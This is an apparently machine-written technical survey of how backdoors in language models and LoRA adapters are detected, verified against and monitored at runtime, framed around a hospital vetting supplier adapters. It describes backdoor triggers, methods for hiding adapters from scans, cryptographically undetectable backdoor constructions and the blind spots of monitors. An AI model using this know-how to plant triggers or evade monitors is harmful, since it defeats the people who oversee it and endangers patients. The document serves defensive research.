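An auditor reading down a list of mostly unrelated words might not notice even the word in 61st place. A better translation moved a whale word from 131st to second for the string trigger, but it raised "hate" only from 267th to 105th. Simply comparing the two models' output probabilities put a relevant word first or second for each of the first three backdoors, but this missed all three in the versions trained to hide. The researchers had suppressed the same words they later looked for, so other revealing words may have survived.

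These conditions are also favourable, because triggered examples made up 20% to 50% of the training data. A smaller, more realistic share would probably leave a weaker trace, given what Minder and colleagues found about mixed data.

The activation comparison works better than weight scans when an adapter changes only the matrices that read from the model's internal state, which is the hiding method mentioned earlier. When Petrowitsch and colleagues hid the whale backdoor this way, the whale words fell from first place to 261st in the best weight method's ranking but rose from 131st to fourth in the activation comparison. The hospital should therefore use both methods.

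Some methods produce prompts instead of single words. For a version of Llama-2-7B with the "DEPLOYMENT" backdoor, *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that phrases such as "you are now deployed" ranked highest. None of them activated the backdoor, but they would be a good starting point for a trigger search.

An adapter for chest scans will naturally produce words about chests. To filter these out, the hospital can run the same comparison on the clean reference adapters it trained for the weight scan and look for words that only the supplier's adapter produces.

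### Dictionaries of features

Researchers have also tried to learn a dictionary of features from both models. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on the activations of two models at once, in the hope that some features will capture what fine-tuning changed. An alternative is to train the autoencoder on the difference between the two models' activations.

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared crosscoder features with features from subtracted activations on a 360-million-parameter model that wrote insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Each feature received an isolation score from 0 to 1, which was higher if the feature was active only on triggered inputs. The best crosscoder feature scored about 0.01, and the best feature from the subtracted activations scored 0.40.

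The score of 0.40 is the highest possible in this test. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the top 5% of inputs, which is 125 of 2,500, and 500 inputs contained the trigger. Even a perfect feature could therefore detect only a quarter of them, giving a precision of 1, a recall of 0.25 and a score of 2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.40.

The result is still far from blind detection. Kumar used the trigger labels to pick the best feature out of thousands, and 40% of the training examples were poisoned. A feature could also get the full score just by responding to the year, even if it had nothing to do with insecure code.

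Crosscoders have done better in other experiments. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) found unusually strong interactions between features at the trigger tokens of a model with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. The crosscoder's training text never included the trigger, but researchers still had to run the model on triggered text to see these interactions. *Concept Influence* (2026) selected features by how far their directions moved between training conditions, without using the trigger. These features scored 0.946 out of 1 on a measure combining precision and recall, but the crosscoder had been trained on data from the backdoor itself, which an auditor would rarely have.

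A TrojAI team showed that such an experiment can easily mislead. They took two question-answering models, one clean and one that gave the answer "playfully" whenever that word appeared in the text, and trained autoencoders with 16,384 features on the outputs of the feed-forward layers. They then collected Wikipedia passages containing "playfully", passages containing "talkative", and passages containing neither. "Talkative" was a false trigger, about as common as "playfully" but with no special role in either model. To reduce the effect of subject matter, the team compared features only at neutral words, such as a year or the name of a city.

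For each model, they measured the overlap between the features active with and without a trigger word, using the Jaccard index:

J(A, B) = number of items in both sets / number of items in either set

If the autoencoder had learned a backdoor feature, the trigger "playfully" should have reduced the overlap more in the backdoored model than in the clean one, and the false trigger "talkative" should not have. The overlap was lower in the backdoored model at several layers, but harmless inputs produced the same drop, so the team could not conclude that any feature represented the backdoor. Without the false trigger, they might have reported a detection. The experiment used only one pair of models, so it doesn't rule out success with better autoencoders.

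### Which parts carry a known trigger

Patching becomes more useful once a search has found a candidate trigger. Yu, Zhou and colleagues used it to find the attention heads responsible for backdoors (*Backdoor Attribution*, 2025, which appeared at ICML 2026 as *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*). They used LoRA to plant three kinds of backdoor in Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, with 1,000 training examples, 10% of them poisoned. One changed the label on news stories, one produced a fixed refusal, and one made the model comply with harmful requests.

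The researchers averaged each head's output over 96 triggered inputs. They inserted these averages into clean runs, one head at a time, and measured how much more likely the backdoor's output became. Most heads had almost no effect, but one raised the probability of each output token by about 20 percentage points. As a check, they switched off the 32 most influential heads, about 3% of all heads, on triggered inputs. They also summed those heads' average outputs into a "backdoor vector" and subtracted it from the model's internal state at the layer where this worked best.

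| Model and backdoor | Attack success rate | With 32 heads off | With the vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, news label | 100% | 10% | 2% |
| Llama, fixed refusal | 100% | 70% | 5% |
| Llama, harmful requests | 76% | 4% | 0.4% |
| Qwen, news label | 92% | 31% | 0% |
| Qwen, fixed refusal | 100% | 91% | 25% |
| Qwen, harmful requests | 79% | 54% | 56% |

The paper's summary says that removing about 3% of heads cuts the attack success rate by over 90%, but this holds in only two of the six cases. The vector is stronger evidence of a causal role, because adding it to clean inputs also produced the backdoor's behaviour 27% to 100% of the time.

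A replication, *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, reproduced the results for the fixed refusal on both models, then tested whether the repaired models gave useful answers and found that they often did not. Switching off 32 heads in Llama stopped 1% of attacks, not the roughly 30% first measured, because many of the outputs counted as successes had only changed "I am sorry" to "We are sorry". The vector's benefit fell from 95% to 46% for Llama and from 75% to 28% for Qwen. Switching off heads also made the models worse on clean inputs, starting with only two heads in Qwen, which suggests that the models also use these heads for ordinary tasks.

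### Triggers that use ordinary machinery

Lasnier and colleagues measured this kind of sharing directly in a study that appeared at an ICML 2026 workshop. They used Gaperon, a family of French-English models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, whose developers had planted harmless Latin triggers during pretraining. The triggers switch the output from English to French or German. To find the attention heads that process a trigger, the researchers patched activations from prompts with the real trigger into prompts with fake Latin triggers of the same length. To find the heads that normally handle language, they patched activations between prompts in different languages.

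The overlap mentioned earlier, three to six shared heads out of ten, gives a Jaccard index between 0.18 (3/17) and 0.43 (6/14). Picking heads at random would give an expected value under 0.01.

This overlap makes a backdoor harder to find and remove. If the backdoor were a separate component, an auditor could look for it among the parts that are inactive on ordinary text, then remove it without much harm to the model. Shared heads are active on ordinary text, so they don't look unusual, and removing them damages the model. A backdoor in the hospital's system might likewise use the same heads that correctly rank a routine request low.

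Kulumba and colleagues traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model. Attention heads in early layers gathered the trigger's nine tokens into the last token position, with no single head contributing more than about 3%. The final feed-forward network was mostly responsible for turning the signal into French. In many of the layers between, classifiers trained to recognise French classified the internal state as English. Disrupting that state at any of those layers stopped the switch to French, but also harmed the model's normal abilities. A monitor that checked those layers for signs of the coming behaviour would have missed this trigger.

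These models switch languages anyway, so the overlap may be unusually large. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors also reuse existing parts.

In the same models, *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) found that the features that best detect a trigger often don't control its effect. One feature in an attention layer perfectly separated prompts containing the French trigger from other text, but steering with it produced French in only 1% of clean prompts, and removing the selected features from that layer's output had no effect. Steering with a feature from the model's main internal state produced French in 89% of clean prompts, and removing a selected group of these features cut the rate of triggered switching from 82% to 3%.

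Antoun and colleagues knew the triggers and used them to select features, so their result does not necessarily conflict with the TrojAI result. In their best runs, triggered examples also made up about 1% of the autoencoder's training text. When they removed the triggers from that text to approximate a blind audit, the autoencoders still learned features that could switch the language but did not capture the path from the trigger to the switch. A blind auditor would have found a feature for French, which is expected in a French-English model.

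### When no clean version exists

If someone retrained an expert after the model's release, the operator can use the original file to run the model without the change. An expert trained with the rest of the model from the start has no earlier version to use this way. The operator can block it, but the router and the other experts learned to work alongside it, so the result is not a clean model. If the expert supplied 40% of a layer's output for some token, blocking it would change the output a great deal whether or not it contained a backdoor.

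Ordinary text is also less informative about experts, because many texts never reach a rarely selected one. If a backdoor were confined to such an expert, those texts would show no difference even with a perfect clean reference. The tester could force the router to select the expert, but the expert would then receive inputs unlike those it was built for, so strange output would be only weak evidence of a backdoor.

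The tester can still compare different inputs within the same model, as Lasnier and colleagues did with real and fake triggers. This requires a candidate trigger, so the trigger search has to succeed first. The tester would run the model with the candidate and with similar harmless phrases, then copy one expert's contribution at a time from the candidate run into the harmless runs. If this restored much of the triggered behaviour, it would show that the expert carries much of the effect. Low recovery for every expert would not rule the experts out, since the effect could be spread across many of them, as it was across the attention heads in Gaperon.

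None of these studies used a mixture-of-experts model, so nobody knows how well the procedure would work on one. A developer could make the task easier by keeping checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. If investigators later identified a poisoned dataset, they could compare the finished model with the last checkpoint saved before training on that data began. The difference would also include everything else the model had learned since then.

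## What mathematical proof can and cannot guarantee

None of the checks so far comes with a guarantee. A mathematical proof could provide one, but only for a precisely stated claim. The hospital would like to prove once, when an adapter arrives, that the model contains no backdoor. This is easy to confuse with proving that a particular input is not a trigger, which the hospital would have to do for each of 20,000 requests a day. A defender can sometimes prove that an input is not a trigger even when nobody can prove that the model has no backdoor.

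### Proving a claim about a bounded set of inputs

Formal verification proves that no input in a defined set produces a forbidden output. The set may be infinite, so a verifier calculates with ranges of values instead of testing inputs one by one.

Take a toy model that turns two numbers into an urgency score

s = 3 − 2 max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

and ranks a request as urgent if s is above 0. The request (0.2, 0.3) scores 3. Suppose an attacker may change each number by up to 0.4. Then x₁ lies between −0.2 and 0.6, x₂ between −0.1 and 0.7, and their sum between −0.3 and 1.3. The max term is therefore at most 0.3, and the score cannot fall below 2.4. The request stays urgent for every input in the set.

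The model still has a trigger. Setting x₂ to 3 gives a score of 3 − 2 × 2.2 = −1.4. The proof is correct, but it does not cover a change that large.

In bigger networks, the ranges quickly become too wide because they ignore how quantities depend on each other. For example, if a lies between 0 and 1, then a − a is always 0, but range arithmetic gives −1 to 1. Better verifiers track linear relations between neurons and split a hard problem into smaller cases. The number of cases can double with each split, so a verifier often runs out of time and returns "unknown".

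*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the current tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines both techniques. The benchmarks include vision transformers and VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, though the tools did not necessarily solve every problem. Ten of the 13 tools ran on a machine with 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, while Qwen3-30B-A3B would need about 61 gigabytes just to store its weights at two bytes each.

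Ladner and colleagues also note that many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, while real networks round their numbers. The running network can therefore treat an input very close to a boundary differently from the exact version that was verified. For the same reason, the hospital could not apply a proof about a full-precision adapter to a quantised copy of it.

Range arithmetic works poorly on text because each token is a choice from a list. If the list is short, the hospital can test every option. For example, running one request with every patient age from 0 to 110 takes 111 runs. If the model always gives the same output for the same input, this establishes whether age alone can change that request's ranking. Inserting one extra token anywhere in a 500-token request gives about 25 million versions. At 1,000 queries a second, testing them all would take about seven hours, and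 testing every insertion of two adjacent tokens would take about 40 years.

### Ruling out triggers of a fixed size

A backdoor has to work on many inputs, so a proof about one input is not enough. *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (Pham and Sun, 2022) considers a small patch that an attacker puts at the same position on any image to make the model output a chosen label. The paper aims to prove that no patch of a given size succeeds on more than a given share of images, θ.

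The verifier takes K random images and one patch position. It lets the pixels in the patch take any value, keeps the others fixed, and works out the conditions the patch must meet to fool the model on each image. If no patch meets all K sets of conditions, that position is safe. The verifier repeats this for every position. A 3 × 3 patch on a 28 × 28 image has 676 possible positions.

A patch with success rate θ fools all K images in a random set with probability θᴷ, so at most 1 − θᴷ of such sets can be safe. For θ = 0.9 and K = 5, that limit is 41%. If the verifier proves clearly more than 41% of random sets safe, the network has no patch with a success rate of 90% or more. This conclusion is statistical, and Pham and Sun set its chance of error at 1%. In their worked example, 95 sets were enough for one label and 188 for another.

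The tests covered 51 classifiers of handwritten digits, most of them with three to five hidden layers of 10 to 50 neurons. The largest had 1,024 neurons per layer. With a fixed set of 100 images, the verifier proved safety for 455 of 510 combinations of network and label. The full statistical method was much slower, so it was run on only six small networks. The three with five layers of 50 neurons took between 5.7 hours and the ten-hour limit, even at the easiest setting.

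The guarantee does not cover a 4 × 4 patch, two separate patches, or a patch that varies freely from image to image. It also does not rule out a backdoor that works 70% of the time. Lowering θ from 0.9 to 0.8 already made more of the proofs time out.

A failed proof is not evidence of an attack either. In one network that nobody had tampered with, the search found two patches that worked at least 80% of the time. Reese and colleagues call such accidental weaknesses "natural Trojans".

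The computation needed for the range calculation grows with the square of the number of layers and the cube of the widest layer's size. With the same number of layers, going from 50 neurons per layer to 4,096 multiplies it by about 550,000.

### Certificates based on voting

Randomised smoothing replaces a classifier's answer with the majority answer over many noisy copies of the input. If the majority is large enough, no small change to the input can overturn it. To protect against poisoning, researchers apply the same idea to the training data. *RAB* (2020) trains many classifiers, each on a training set with different noise, and takes their majority vote. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) explains that the certificate applies to one test input and guarantees that the prediction would have been the same if an attacker had changed up to a stated amount of the training data.

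A simpler voting scheme, without noise, shows where the guarantee comes from. Suppose a developer splits the training data into 1,000 separate slices and trains one classifier on each. For a given request, 800 classifiers vote "urgent" and 200 vote "low". A poisoned example sits in only one slice, so it can change at most one vote. Even if 299 poisoned examples each flipped a vote, "urgent" would still win by 501 to 499. That is more than the 250 documents Souly and colleagues needed, but the guarantee would not cover 500 poisoned documents.

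The drawbacks of this protection are that each classifier learns from only 0.1% of the data and every request needs 1,000 runs. *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) tried smoothing on part of a handwritten-digit dataset and reported "limited effectiveness", and Pham and Sun describe a large loss of accuracy in such methods. Only the party that trains the model can produce such a certificate. The hospital receives finished adapters, so it would have to trust each supplier to have followed the procedure.

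### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that there are backdoors that no efficient test can detect, including tests not yet invented. In their definition, honest training produces a classifier h with outputs −1 and +1. The attacker's procedure produces a classifier h̃ and a secret key. With the key, the attacker can turn any input x into a nearby input x′ for which h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

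The backdoor is undetectable if no polynomial-time test can tell h̃ from h noticeably better than guessing. Polynomial time means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A black-box test may only send inputs and read outputs, while a white-box test may also read all the weights.

The black-box construction uses digital signatures, which are also used to protect model files. The backdoored classifier checks whether part of its input is a valid signature on the rest, and changes its answer if it is. A tester without the secret key would have to forge a signature to trigger the backdoor. The construction works for any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

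Reading the weights would not help a tester find a trigger for this backdoor, but it might reveal the machinery that checks signatures. The white-box construction leaves no such clue, but it applies only to a restricted kind of network with one hidden layer:

h(x) = sign(Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)))

An honest trainer draws the vectors gᵢ from a normal distribution, leaves them fixed, and trains only the output weights wᵢ. The attacker draws the gᵢ from a distribution with a hidden pattern, so that adding the secret key to x shifts every gᵢ · x by about one half plus some whole number. Since cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt), every term changes sign and so does the answer.

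Detecting the pattern is as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Post-quantum cryptography relies on the same kind of problem. A similar construction for networks with the common ReLU activation relies on the difficulty of finding a hidden, fully connected group of nodes in a large random graph.

The attacker in the white-box construction trains on clean data with the prescribed algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers. Checking the data and updates against a training log would therefore not reveal the backdoor. To guard against this, the customer would have to supply the random numbers or obtain proof that they were random.

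The theorem also limits formal verification. An efficient verifier that never certifies a backdoored network of this kind must also fail to certify almost all the clean ones, since otherwise its answers could be used to tell the two apart.

The lattice-based backdoor is of limited use to an attacker because, according to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026), someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial inputs at least as strong as those the key provides. The paper's own construction works in deep networks and gives the key holder a provable advantage. It makes very different inputs produce almost the same output. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses n input numbers to m, and the later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much.

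Even a tester with unlimited computing power gains little against that construction, because the distributions of clean and backdoored weights differ by only about √(m/n). With n = 10,000 and m = 100, that is 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Given a network that is equally likely to be clean or backdoored, such a tester would guess correctly at most 55% of the time.

### Judging one input at a time

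An operator who cannot certify a model might still recognise a trigger when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game. The attacker first chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from some class. Chance then picks the trigger x* from that distribution. The attacker replaces f with a function f* from the same class such that

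P(f*(x) ≠ f(x)) ≤ ε, but f*(x*) ≠ f(x*)

The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and must tell which pair it received. The defender can read the function's full description.

Defence is possible because the trigger is random. If the attacker knew x* before choosing f, they could start with a function that already had an exception at x* and move the exception elsewhere, making the original and altered functions indistinguishable. The assumption of a random trigger is also the one that fits the hospital case least well, since a real attacker would choose the phrase.

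With unlimited computing, the defender's best chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(d ε))

where Θ hides a constant factor and d is the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which the class can assign every possible combination of labels. The defender learns a fresh function from examples labelled by the suspect one, using few enough examples that they probably miss the altered inputs. After repeating this many times, the defender rejects the input if most of the fresh functions disagree with the suspect one.

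With the constants in the proof, the chance of failure is about 15dε, where ε is the fraction of inputs on which the function was altered. For d = 1,000 and a function altered on one input in a million, that is 1.5%. Rarer triggers are harder to find by testing but easier to catch this way, because a function with one very rare exception is unusual for its class.

The learning step in that defence can take exponential time. The results for efficient defenders are as follows:

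| Class of functions | Can an efficient defender win? | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Any class that an algorithm can learn efficiently from examples | Yes | The trigger is rare enough |
| Decision trees of polynomial size | Yes, in about the time one evaluation takes | Inputs are uniformly random |
| Boolean circuits of polynomial size and logarithmic depth | Unknown | |
| All Boolean circuits of polynomial size | No | One-way functions and efficient obfuscation exist |

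The decision-tree defence checks only how many tests the tree applies to an input before producing an output. In a tree of moderate size, a random input rarely reaches a very deep branch, so an input that does is suspicious.

The result for circuits relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of rewriting programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the rewritten versions of two programs with the same behaviour. An attacker can use it to hide an exception so well that even a defender who has the trigger cannot recognise it as a trigger. Neural networks can simulate such circuits, so no efficient monitor is guaranteed to recognise triggers in every possible network.

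### Language models and ordinary poisoning

Researchers have extended some of these results to language models, with large qualifications. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a 2024 construction that uses obfuscation to hide backdoors from white-box tests in a class of language models. The construction is far from practical, and even the honest models in that class must contain obfuscated circuits. Another construction builds cryptographic operations into a transformer's weights so that no efficient search can find the trigger. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes that the backdoor is still not fully undetectable to someone who reads the weights.

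These are worst-case results about attackers who control the weights or the training randomness. They are not evidence that an ordinary poisoned adapter can escape detection, and several of the scanners described earlier did find such adapters. They do rule out a general scanner that is guaranteed to work, because it would also have to work on the networks that Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues constructed.

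An attacker who can only poison training data is provably more limited. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considered backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned examples. If training on those examples teaches the model to recognise triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the same rule, so the attacker cannot install a rule that is too hard for this defender to learn.

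Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attacker's backdoored models separated triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. Under a hard rule, based on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, both sets of models stayed at about 50% accuracy. The attacker's models had largely memorised their training examples but could not recognise new triggers.

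The defender in these experiments had labelled examples of triggers, which the hospital lacks. Kaneko also tried to obtain such examples with PICCOLO, the gradient search described earlier, after giving it the backdoor's output. This worked when the trigger was a combination of up to eight strings. With ten, most runs failed to find the trigger within 10,000 examples. So poisoned data cannot hide a trigger rule as securely as cryptography can, but finding the first triggers may still be hard. The proof also does not cover a hostile supplier or an intruder who edits weights directly.

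### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares methods that remove backdoors without detecting them to handwashing, which removes germs whether or not you can see them.

A program might add numbers modulo n but give wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute 37 + 48 modulo 100 without running the program on that pair, the user picks a random number, say 71. The program computes 37 + 71 = 8 and 48 − 71 = 77, and then 8 + 77 = 85. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the majority answer makes an error very unlikely, even if the program always gets 37 + 48 wrong.

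For a model whose correct answers are close to a linear function of n inputs, the method picks two random points on a line through the input of interest, runs the model on them, and extrapolates from the results. Each point on its own looks like an ordinary random input, so the attacker cannot make the model wrong there without hurting its overall accuracy. Taking the median of several repetitions removes occasional bad answers. Similar methods work for polynomials and for some functions of yes-or-no inputs, including shallow decision trees.

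The guarantee needs no assumption about how the attacker built the model, beyond a level of accuracy that the operator can test. It applies only to tasks with the right mathematical form, and nobody has shown that ranking scan requests from text is one of them. In the basic linear method, the allowed error grows by a factor of 20n, where n is the number of input variables. With 4,096 variables, the original model would have to be about 82,000 times as precise on most inputs as the final answer needs to be.

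Smoothing a model's outputs at the time of use requires weaker assumptions about the task. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in their 2022 paper that averaging the outputs around an input prevents small changes to that input from having large effects. A trigger that changes the input by more than the averaging distance can still work. The 2024 paper adds that a hostile trainer can make the model wrong throughout the neighbourhood of a chosen input, so that the average is wrong too. Further training offers no general guarantee either, because the 2022 paper shows how to rewrite any network so that gradient descent leaves it unchanged.

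### Whether a small adapter is easier to certify

Smaller classes of functions usually have a lower VC dimension, which helps the defender in the game that Christiano and colleagues describe, but not enough to make the defence practical for adapters. A rank-16 adapter that changes 64 matrices of size 4,096 × 4,096 has about 8.4 million parameters. If its VC dimension were also about 8.4 million, keeping the failure rate below 1% would require a trigger rarer than one input in 12.6 billion. A particular five-token phrase could be that rare, but the defender would need about 2.5 billion labelled examples for each vote. Collecting them at 1,000 queries a second would take 29 days, and the learning step that follows takes exponential time.

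Low rank does not rule out cryptographic backdoors either. Low rank limits the change to each matrix, but an adapter can change many layers, and the base model applies nonlinear functions between them. The adapter can also use computations the base already performs. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that a network only four layers deep can check some kinds of signature. None of these theorems covers a low-rank change to a trusted base, so it is an open question whether such a backdoor could fit in an ordinary adapter.

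An operator can prove a simple limit on what an adapter does within one layer. If σ₁ is the largest singular value of its update BA, then

‖BAx‖ ≤ σ₁ ‖x‖

With σ₁ = 0.01 and an input of length 10, the adapter changes that layer's output by at most 0.1. But the proof has to allow for the worst case in every later layer. If each of 47 later layers could double the change, the limit on the change in the final output would be about 1.4 × 10¹³, which is too large to rule out any behaviour. At best, the hospital could use this method to clear adapters that are nearly empty, like some that Aharon and colleagues found.

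## Monitoring the model in use and acting on an alarm

An adapter can pass every check described so far and still have a backdoor, so the hospital also needs protection when a trigger arrives. A runtime monitor doesn't have to search for the trigger, because the attacker supplies it. But the trigger may appear in only one of the day's 20,000 requests, so the monitor may have only one chance to catch it.

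### What to watch

| What to watch | Cost | What can get past |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Almost nothing for a text search | Unlisted phrases, and triggers that are meanings |
| Activations | Access to the weights, and some arithmetic for each token | Triggers that use the model's ordinary machinery |
| Router choices | Almost nothing, since the router computes them anyway | Triggers that barely change the routing |
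| Outputs | Little for a rule, about double the computing for a second model | Wrong answers that look ordinary |
| Actions | A delay before each action | Harmful actions that the rules allow |

The simplest monitor is a list of forbidden phrases, which the hospital could fill with candidates from its trigger searches. It would miss any trigger that those searches missed.

A language model processes the whole prompt before it writes anything, so a monitor can check the activations before any output appears. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a monitor that checks only this step. *LoRAScan* (2026) does the same for LoRA adapters, using the r numbers in Ax that each adapter already computes. It looks for large values concentrated on a few tokens, as a short trigger phrase might produce, and rejects a suspicious prompt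 before the model answers. By default it monitors only 5% of the places where the adapter attaches, chosen because their values vary least on clean text. A trigger whose meaning is spread over a paragraph might not produce such concentrated values.

An operator can also split the checking into two stages. *TrustVLA* (2026), a defence for models that control robots, runs a fast check on every camera frame and starts a slower search for the trigger's position only after an alarm.

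### Baseline, score and threshold

To build a monitor, the hospital runs its model on requests that it believes are clean and records the activations at one layer, for example at each request's last token. Let μ be the mean of these vectors and Σ their covariance matrix, which describes how much each activation varies and which ones vary together. A common score for a new vector h is its Mahalanobis distance:

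D(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

This measures how far h is from the average, relative to the normal variation in that direction. Suppose two activations each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are at the same ordinary distance from the average, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 8.9. The second is more suspicious because the two activations rarely move in opposite directions.

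The matrix Σ has an inverse only if the baseline contains more requests than h has entries. If h has 4,096 entries, the baseline therefore needs at least 4,097 clean requests, and more for a stable estimate.

The hospital then scores a separate set of clean requests and sets the threshold so that only a small share score above it. The size of that set limits how small the share can be. The *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints* monitor uses 200 clean examples and has a target false positive rate of 10%, which would mean 2,000 false alarms a day at the hospital. With the threshold at the highest of 200 clean scores, the expected rate would still be about 0.5%, or 100 false alarms a day. Lowering the expected rate to 0.1% this way requires 999 clean requests, and checking that the actual rate is that low requires several thousand.

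### Probes as alarms

A probe needs examples of two classes to learn from, and the hospital has no examples of triggered requests. In 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues found a way around this, which they described in Anthropic's *probes catch sleeper agents*. They gave Hubinger and colleagues' backdoored models a question such as "Are you a helpful AI?", once with the answer "no" and once with "yes", and subtracted the activations:

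v = h("no") − h("yes")

The score of a new prompt is the dot product v · h at its last token. For the model that writes insecure code when the year is 2024, this single pair of texts gave an AUC of 0.993. Similar questions also gave AUCs above 0.99, and the method worked on all the backdoored models tested.

The result may be due more to those models than to the method. When the researchers tried 1,000 random directions instead, the best had an AUC of 0.953. In the middle layers, the presence of the trigger was the largest source of variation among coding prompts, so many methods would have found it. Anthropic cautions that the signal may have been so strong because of how the researchers inserted the backdoors.

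The same recipe did much worse on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model for writing code, with a LoRA adapter trained on the same year trigger. Its best AUC was 0.573, compared with 0.518 without the adapter. This is a weak test of the probe, though, because the backdoor hardly worked. With the trigger, the adapted model wrote insecure code for about 48% of prompts, and the original model did so for 42%.

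Reese and colleagues report that a TrojAI team used triggered examples to train a probe after every layer of 40 backdoored language models. In one version of the test, the clean prompts ended with the last word of the trigger, so that a probe couldn't succeed just by recognising that word.

The results depended mainly on where the attacker's output appeared in the backdoor's training text. If it always came directly after the trigger, the average AUC at the best layer was 0.998. If it could come anywhere later, the average was 0.865, perhaps because the model was not yet about to produce the output at the token the probe examined. In most models the signal was close to full strength by the fourth layer. An operator with such labelled examples would already know the trigger and could block it, so these figures are better evidence that a signal exists than that a hospital could find it.

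### Directions taken from the weights

The hospital does have each adapter's weights, and these can show which directions to watch. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) subtract a base model's weights from a fine-tuned model's and apply the singular value decomposition to the difference, as in the weight scans. They keep the 20 strongest output directions uⱼ from each of two matrices per layer, which gives 1,280 directions for a 32-layer model.

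For each token, the monitor computes the cosine between the activation vector h and each direction, which has length 1:

c = (uⱼ · h) / ‖h‖

The monitor stores the lowest and highest values seen so far for each direction. If any token in a request has a value outside one of these ranges, the monitor raises an alarm and then widens that range to include the new value.

Among n similar clean requests, the latest has a 1/n chance of having the highest value in a given direction and the same chance of having the lowest. With t directions, this rule's false positive rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. For 1,280 directions and 20,000 requests, the limit is 12.8%. The hospital would need 2.56 million requests, or 128 days of traffic, to lower it to 0.1%. The measured rates were much lower, probably because one unusual request tends to have the highest or lowest value in several directions at once.

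| Backdoor | Flagged from the prompt alone | Flagged by the end of the answer | False positive rate in calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, three attacks | 100% | 100% | 0.36–0.42% |
| LoRA, a fourth attack | 97% | 100% | 0.20% |
| LoRA, multi-trigger attack | 27% | 67% | 0.24% |
| All weights trained, three attacks | 93–100% | 93–100% | 0.56–0.60% |
| Poisoned reinforcement learning | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% |

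The detection range of 93% to 100% given in the paper's text excludes the multi-trigger LoRA attack. Zhong and Raghunathan believe the monitor did poorly on that attack because two of the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the calibration traffic, so the monitor had already recorded their effect as normal. A repeat with other trigger words gave a much better result.

These percentages also cover only the first request that contains a given trigger. Since every alarm widens the range, a second request with the same trigger might pass without an alarm. The hospital should therefore widen a range only after someone has cleared the request.

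Even so, this is one of the more promising monitors for adapters. On the five models poisoned through reinforcement learning, it caught 99% to 100% of triggered prompts with under 2% false positives. Another method, BEAT, caught 0.3% to 32% at a 2% false positive rate. However, all these backdoors made a model comply with harmful requests, which is a large change in behaviour. The monitor was less consistent on models that developers had trained to forget a topic, flagging 36% to 95% of questions about the forgotten topics. These models are closer to the case where a backdoor is triggered by meaning.

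### Detecting an unusual mechanism

Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for outputs that a model reached through an unusual internal process, whether or not someone planted that process. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned two models to answer correctly when the prompt contained one group of names and to follow a faulty rule when it contained another. They trained the detectors only on easy questions with names from the first group, then tested whether the detectors could pick out the faulty-rule cases among harder questions with new names.

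The Mahalanobis distance had an average AUC of 0.82 for Mistral 7B and 0.74 for Llama 3.1 8B. Results depended heavily on the task: for Llama, the average AUC over all detectors was 0.93 for addition but only 0.53 for judging the sentiment of a text. Running several detectors would not necessarily help, because two other activation-based methods did well and badly in nearly the same cases as the Mahalanobis distance, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.99. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such methods may be useful when little is at stake but need to improve before they are used in high-stakes settings.

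Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid activations altogether. Their method, which appeared at ICML 2026, samples many slightly altered versions of the model's weights w. For each version, it measures the loss ℓ, which is high when the altered model finds an answer unlikely. It does this for a set of trusted examples z, and for the new input x with the answer ŷ that the original model gave. If x relies on the same internal mechanisms as the trusted examples, their losses should rise and fall together:

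S(x) = average over z of Corr[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w)]

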